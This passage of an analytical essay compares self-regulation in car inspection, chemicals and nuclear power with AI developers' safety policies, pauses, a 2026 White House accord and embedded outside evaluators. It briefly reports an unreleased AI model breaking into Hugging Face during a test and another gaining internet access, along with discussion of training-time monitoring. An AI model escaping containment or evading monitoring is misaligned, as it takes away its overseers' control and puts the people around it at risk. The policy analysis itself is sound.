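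In a study of 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010, each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area and year. Since 93% of cars passed on average, roughly one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead for each additional garage.

Cars in areas with many garages might simply be in better condition. To separate leniency from honest differences, Bennett and colleagues compared garages and cars for which the temptation to cheat differs:

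| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra garage nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages that test only their owner's fleet | −0.82 |

The comparison by model year relies on a difference in the test rules. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before the test, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks, which take further driving to complete. The rules allow two incomplete checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so this works less often on newer cars. Competition raised pass rates only for the older cars, where cheating was easier. However, the estimate groups all older cars together and all newer cars together, so part of the difference may reflect the cars' age rather than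 the rule.

New garages responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones, and 40% of new garages closed within a year. This fits Shleifer's argument that businesses struggling to survive are the least able to afford to act ethically.

The fleet garages test vehicles such as police cars and utility vans and have no outside customers to lose, so Bennett and colleagues expected nearby competitors to have no effect on them. But the fleet garages' pass rates fell as the number of nearby garages rose. Fleets may be an imperfect comparison, or vehicles in crowded areas may be in worse condition. If the vehicles are in worse condition, the main estimate would understate leniency. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively establish cause and effect.

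The effect in New York is small, perhaps because most garages there already had competitors. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where the government decides how many inspection companies may operate in each area. Using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, they compared results for the same cars and companies before and after a new competitor arrived. Its arrival raised the overall pass rate by nearly 10 percentage points. For emissions alone, the pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, which halved the number of rejections.

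The increase was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they found almost no effect. The race models in the earlier sections have a similar pattern, in which going from one developer to two always increases the danger but adding more may not.

Air pollution rose by about 20% near monitoring stations in the Chilean areas with a new competitor. Traffic accidents did not detectably increase, although the companies also became more lenient about safety faults. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers who learn of a safety fault repair it afterwards or drive more carefully. Drivers have less reason to repair a faulty exhaust system, because it mainly harms other people.

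### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

Companies can also try to restrain one another. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's accident damaged them all. In 1989 the industry's US trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that all its members had to adopt.

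The code contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox studied the code in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any member for breaking it, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, using official reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. After the code began, non-members' yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about 2.

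Members also improved more slowly than similar companies, but this difference is not statistically clear once the analysis allows for permanent differences between companies. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the code failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it. In a later study with more years of data, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme.

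The same economists found the opposite for accidents. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. With a different statistical method, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant and attracts attention, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

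The code may also have protected the industry's reputation without reducing its emissions. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other chemical companies after a major crisis, and less after the industry began to regulate itself. King and Lenox point out that overfishing directly hurts the fishermen who share a fishery, but pollution hurts chemical companies only through public opinion, which a trade association can try to influence without cutting pollution.

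From 2005 the association required outside certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King viewed the reforms favourably, citing 2005 research in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. Studies with data up to 2010 are a better test of certification, and their results are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

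A certifier can confirm that a company follows its procedures without requiring it to pollute less, which may explain the disappointing result for emissions.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The US nuclear industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, INPO inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months.

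INPO's reviews are highly critical but private. Executives representing every US nuclear station take part, and in *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010), people in the industry say that chief executives' involvement is the key to INPO's success. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, reports that before the accident many utility managers had treated nuclear plants like any other power station and left daily operations to others.

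A serious accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public and the government against every operator, hence the title of the standard account, *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994). The nuclear engineer and blogger Jack Devanney notes that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, also in effect makes the plants insure one another. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

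Mutual exposure gives operators a strong reason to inspect a careless peer. It does not by itself make that peer careful, because most of the damage a careless operator does to the industry still falls on others. The others can use insurance to put pressure on it, and the federal regulator provides a stronger threat. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases.

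US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% of the time in the years before 2010. These figures measure reliability rather than safety, and there were no non-members to compare with INPO's members, so its contribution is hard to separate from the regulator's. A plant that runs without interruption sells more electricity, so many of INPO's improvements probably paid for themselves.

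### Where AI development fits

King considers penalties the most important condition for successful self-regulation, followed by impartial checks and a way to revise the rules. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, attribute INPO's greater success to fewer companies, weaker economic competition and a regulator that could punish offenders.

An AI developer that writes its own safety rules and judges its own compliance is much like an early member of Responsible Care. Outside audits would add little if they checked only whether the developer had followed its own procedures. If developers could choose their auditors, the auditors would also be tempted, like the garages, to pass clients in order to keep them. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area a single inspection company, or assigning drivers to particular stations. A regulator could similarly assign auditors to AI developers.

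Auditors would also need to look for the right dangers. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, part of the US Oil Spill Commission's inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the oil company BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% in the decade to 2009. During that decade, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that managers had rewarded preventing personal injuries but neglected major hazards. An AI company could likewise reduce its chatbot's everyday errors while the risk of a catastrophe grew.

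Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and an accident at any one of them could turn the public against them all. But AI developers compete much more directly than the utilities did. Peer inspectors from a rival company would see research that could help their employer catch up. Developers also have no equivalent of the nuclear operators' shared liability, although one expert in the opening section's survey proposed a jointly owned insurer, which could create one.

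Both the chemical and nuclear schemes followed accidents that their industries survived, a warning that AI developers may not get.

AI differs from these industries most in the prize for being first. A lenient garage wins a few customers, and a utility that skips maintenance saves some money, but neither can take over its industry. Suppose that membership of a safety scheme is worth $10 million a year to a developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.9. Expulsion would cost it future benefits worth $90 million today. The threat of expulsion would deter the developer from cheating to save $50 million, but not from cheating to raise its chance of winning a $1 billion prize by ten percentage points, which is worth $100 million. The winner might also no longer need insurance or the goodwill of its rivals. The older industries are therefore a better guide to AI if the lead keeps changing hands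 than if one company can win it permanently.

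## What single companies promised and did under competitive pressure

AI companies' own record goes back only to 2023. Several have published safety policies, and in 2026 some gave up time, computing power or a customer to keep a constraint their rivals did not share.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had such a document. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

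Anthropic's promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it widened. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

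On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a competitive disadvantage it expected but had not yet experienced.

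Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change: its tests often could not establish whether a model had reached a dangerous level, governments had acted slowly, and one company could hardly meet the highest security standards alone. It kept the safeguards already in force, which it had introduced without waiting for its rivals and at what it called reasonable cost.

The timing supports a less generous reading, because Anthropic removed a rule just as it came close to applying. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached a threshold defined by the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. If a model reached that threshold, the old policy required the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The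 new policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. The public lost less information than this suggests, because Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and the new policy requires broader risk reports every three to six months.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it. In their view, a company that could not meet its own standard had three choices: pause and fall behind, use the exit and be tempted to play down the added risk, or drop the promise openly. They write that they had never thought a pause likely. If rivals had the same doubts, the promise could not have influenced them. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, so the main penalty for dropping a promise is damage to the company's reputation.

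Anthropic replaced its old promise with new ones that depend on its competitors. Both promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for such progress, based on what it expected from future models.

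| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | No, but it will make a significant effort to match it |
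| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No |

The last row follows from the other three and describes the race that worries people most. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in such cases, but it doesn't promise to. In the first row, Anthropic would spend its lead on safety, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. The second row is a conditional commitment that depends on Anthropic's own judgment of its rivals.

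### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI had published a similar escape clause ten months earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach "High" capability, and during development as well for those that reach "Critical" capability. But OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements".

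OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

These conditions restrain OpenAI less as its rivals become more careless. Once one dangerous system is available to everybody, a second adds less to the overall risk. The last condition sets only a minimum, which depends on the rival's safeguards. If those safeguards stopped 40% of dangerous requests, that condition alone would let OpenAI lower its own rate from 95% to 41%. OpenAI also decides whether it has met all four conditions.

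*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the update. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, said that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions and that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall to see the framework updated but objected that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. Other experts praised the framework's clearer risk categories.

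The clause doesn't fully support Marcus's charge, because it permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards but isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so. Publishing the clause could even discourage rivals from being careless by threatening retaliation, but only if a rival cares more about the added danger than about being ahead.

### Keeping a promise and rewriting it

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on safety pledges they had made to the US government since 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 scored zero. The scores depend on what each company had made public, so a company with excellent but secret security would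 also have scored zero.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that hurried tests were worse. In May 2025, the month its stricter safeguards first took effect, it narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, saying that few employees could steal a model. Both changes may have been sensible, but a company that writes, interprets and revises its own rules rarely has to break them, so its compliance record is weak evidence of how much they constrain it.

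### A limit that cost Anthropic a customer

In the same week that it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic kept its ban on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The US Defense Department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In response, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued and won partial relief that spring.

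OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours, saying it contained similar limits. A rival therefore picked up the business, consistent with the lost-ground claim. But consumers moved toward Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend.

Anthropic's contract with the department had been worth up to $200 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That revenue was more than $11.5 billion, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to Liu (2026) in *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The supply-chain label put far more at risk, because many large companies sell to the military.

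These figures show that Anthropic could afford to refuse, but not how much the refusal cost. Calculating that would require knowing the revenue Anthropic would have earned if it had accepted the department's terms, kept the contract and missed the publicity, which nobody can observe. The same problem arises whenever a developer restrains itself and then prospers or struggles, and there are too few frontier developers to find a close match for comparison.

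The two decisions that week suggest that constraints are easier to keep when a company can estimate what it will lose by keeping them. Anthropic could make that estimate for its limits on military use because they ruled out particular actions. A company that keeps a promise to pause loses more for as long as its rivals keep advancing, so the loss has no upper bound.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

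Two events had led to the pause. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI also thought that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped, so nobody had been monitoring it.

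OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring uses roughly 20% extra computing power. That is a sixth of the new total, and according to Liu it applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors, so Constantin overstates it by calling it "a fifth of the machine".

OpenAI paused training at an awkward time commercially. Liu reports that its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter, and that investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. The pause suggests that competition does not always override restraint. OpenAI's written rules may have helped, since they required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and in September its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to qualify as Critical. But on the day of the pause, OpenAI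 also announced that it was rewriting those rules because they no longer suited the systems it was building.

In a second pause, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates from 20 September to 1 October, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has since described pausing as a competitive cost, according to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), which does not estimate the size of that cost.

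Both pauses followed a containment failure. A company that has just lost control of a model has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever its ethics, so these pauses are weaker evidence of an ethical constraint than they would be if nothing had gone wrong. Liu also quotes online commenters who suspected marketing or wondered whether other laboratories would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a pause made for safety from one made for these other reasons. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so any competitive loss would take months to appear.

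PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's decision with the position of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who argued that the real danger was concentrating AI in a few companies. Like the doubter in the opening section's stag hunt, a competitor with that view has little reason to match OpenAI's restraint.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

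Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that in November the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. By Anthropic's account, the delay did not follow an accident. Amodei wrote that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if necessary.

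He called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. It would use up between 12% and 23% of a 6 to 12 month lead over a Chinese rival.

Anthropic may lose less from the announced six-week pause in pretraining than it appears. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. A third pointed out that safety problems had recently slowed OpenAI by a similar amount, in which case Anthropic's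 relative position may hardly have changed.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei proposed a law that would initially require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

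The mathematician Olle Häggström finds a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations separate today's AI from systems that nobody can stop, so the waits would delay those systems by 84 days in total. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

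Even 84 days overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If a new model would make their work 25% faster, each wait sets them back only 2.8 days at the new speed, or about 17 days over six generations. If it would double their speed, the setback is seven days per wait. The rule does not stop safety researchers from using the new model at once, so its main benefit may be that they could get a two-week start on their colleagues.

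### Moonshot's weaker hacker

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The other cases lack a measurement like this, which compares the model with and without the constraint. Nobody can make that comparison for a whole company.

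The predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model still made about 83% of the improvement it would have made without the constraint. The constraint slowed the growth of a dangerous ability but did not come close to reversing it. Moonshot's model still led all models with downloadable weights in December on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

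A lower test score does not show that the company lost business, because the test does not measure customers' reactions. Some security firms may have chosen another model because of the score, while other customers may have felt safer with this one.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that one company's restraint can lead others to imitate it, which he calls a "race to the top." His example is recruitment. He writes that many of the people who join Anthropic do so because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect at times among customers and in the media. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and presents the race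 to the top as a counterweight.

The spread of safety policies fits his account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have them. California, New York and the European Union have since required some developers by law to have such documents. Other companies might have written policies anyway under government pressure, but Anthropic's gave them an example to copy.

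Copying can also lower standards. Anthropic broadened the exception that lets it depart from its commitments when competitors are careless, and OpenAI published a similar exception six months later, although that order does not prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

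The recruitment evidence comes from Anthropic's chief executive and from people who chose Anthropic, so it leaves out candidates who preferred a rival because it moved faster or paid more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job, which would lead other companies to overestimate its appeal.

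Amodei also concedes that leading has a drawback. A company at the front can do more to raise others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's example lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 18%, but its presence at the front sped up the race enough to add more than two percentage points, the strategy would do net harm. Nobody has measured either effect. Mowshowitz thinks the trade-off is a bad one because he considers even the best current practice far from adequate. He also takes up Amodei's point, made in a footnote, that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, a careful company could give up some speed and keep part of its influence.

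Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz judges the record as mixed, with only some decisions involving a real short-term sacrifice. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic would face new accusations of using frightening scenarios as marketing, or of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

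Critics who call safety commitments marketing and supporters of a race to the top both assume that a reputation for responsibility attracts customers and staff. A commercial motive therefore does not undermine the race-to-the-top theory, which depends on restraint being rewarded. The problem is restraint that costs more than the reputation is worth, because rivals then have no commercial reason to copy it. Anthropic's own policy follows this pattern. The company promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard only where the cost is comparable, and it does not promise to delay a model to do so.

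## Joint restraint and binding rules in 2026

If rivals have no commercial reason to copy a company's costly precaution, the company can ask them to adopt it jointly or ask a government to require it of everyone. AI companies did both in the second half of 2026.

The models in the earlier sections suggest four conditions for such restraint to last. Developers must be able to see when a rival breaks the rule, because retaliation deters little if cheating stays hidden. Someone must penalise breaches. Every developer that could win the race must take part, or the members will fear losing to an outsider. Finally, a single breach must not bring a very large gain, because a developer that can win outright by cheating once has little to fear from its rivals afterwards.

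### What people said and what companies signed

"Pacing the Frontier", the July petition for government help in preparing a slowdown, bound none of the signatories' employers.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Oreskovic 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Four days later Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step.

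In 2023 he had thought a slowdown pointless, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, and researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

Leaders of three rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of these messages contained a limit or a date. Altman did promise to admit evaluators as Anthropic had, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement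 on safety* (2026). He also told Fortune that he expected the companies to work out a joint plan.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

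The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, none of which requires an auditor to finish an audit. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

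On 30 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on AI, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The speed limits include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor.

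Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed a series of shared capability limits. Laboratories would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not specify the first limit or name an inspector or a penalty.

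Perplexity would be an awkward basis for an agreement between companies to limit their models. Scores are comparable only if every laboratory uses the same test text and none has trained on it. Later training and better tools can also make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models more capable.

The table applies the four conditions to the main proposals. It leaves out the July petition because the petition contains no promise a company could break.

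| Arrangement | Can rivals see a breach? | Penalty for a breach | Who is outside | Gain from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators can, but rivals depend on what they may publish | Damage to reputation | Every developer that has not invited them | Small, since access costs little speed |
| White House Accord | Yes for hiring an auditor, but not for whether controls work | Damage to reputation | Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers, among others | Small, since the accord does not limit speed |
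| Amodei's waiting period | Only with inspectors inside the company | Depends on the law | Developers beyond the reach of US law | Large |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Only with a common test and an inspector | None proposed | Any laboratory that does not agree | Large |

The accord that six companies signed gives them little reason to cheat. They all signed on the same day, so none had to go first without knowing whether the others would follow. The two proposals that would slow the race have not been adopted, and they need the strongest enforcement because companies would gain the most by breaking them.

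By early December, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each independently paused some work. The accord's first deadline was still more than three weeks away.

### Inspectors with office badges

Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would work inside a company without belonging to it, with desks, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could withdraw the invitation.

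Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, in a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The lack of payment matters because the garages and certifiers in the earlier section on other industries depended on the customers they inspected.

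METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes mainly from an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

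The same investigation found a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it had told the public. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It judged that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

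The rounding choice matters because Anthropic's policy attaches special duties, including its promises to delay under certain conditions, to models that roughly double the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have thought that they had not yet reached it.

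Anthropic's best estimate was below two, so its wording was not plainly false, and the company itself gave METR the document that revealed the uncertainty. The episode still supports using outside evaluators, because a company that reports on itself can choose the most favorable of several defensible descriptions, and outsiders cannot tell that it had a choice.

METR's figures also show why a limit on the rate of progress would be hard to enforce. If a law forbade developers to exceed twice the historical pace, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 would not be precise enough for either a regulator or Anthropic to prove whether the company had complied. A waiting period is much easier to check, because an evaluator with access to a company's logs could find out whether its researchers had used the new model during the 60 days.

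### Showing rivals enough, but not too much

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable when developers are racing each other, but a company could give the same reason for withholding evidence that embarrasses it.

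The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic have improved. For a review published in October, Anthropic could veto publication, and the reviewers had only the company's internal risk report to work from. Anthropic made no redactions to that review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) expected later work to have different terms. In November, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether important findings depended on the missing evidence.

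Rivals may not need that evidence. In the model of a rising safety threshold, pacing can survive if each firm learns soon enough how far the other has advanced, even if it does not learn how the other did so. A trustworthy verdict would be enough. METR published its verdict 12 weeks after arriving at Anthropic and a week after leaving. That is fast enough for the slow-moving example in the earlier section, but it might not be if profits and risks changed much faster.

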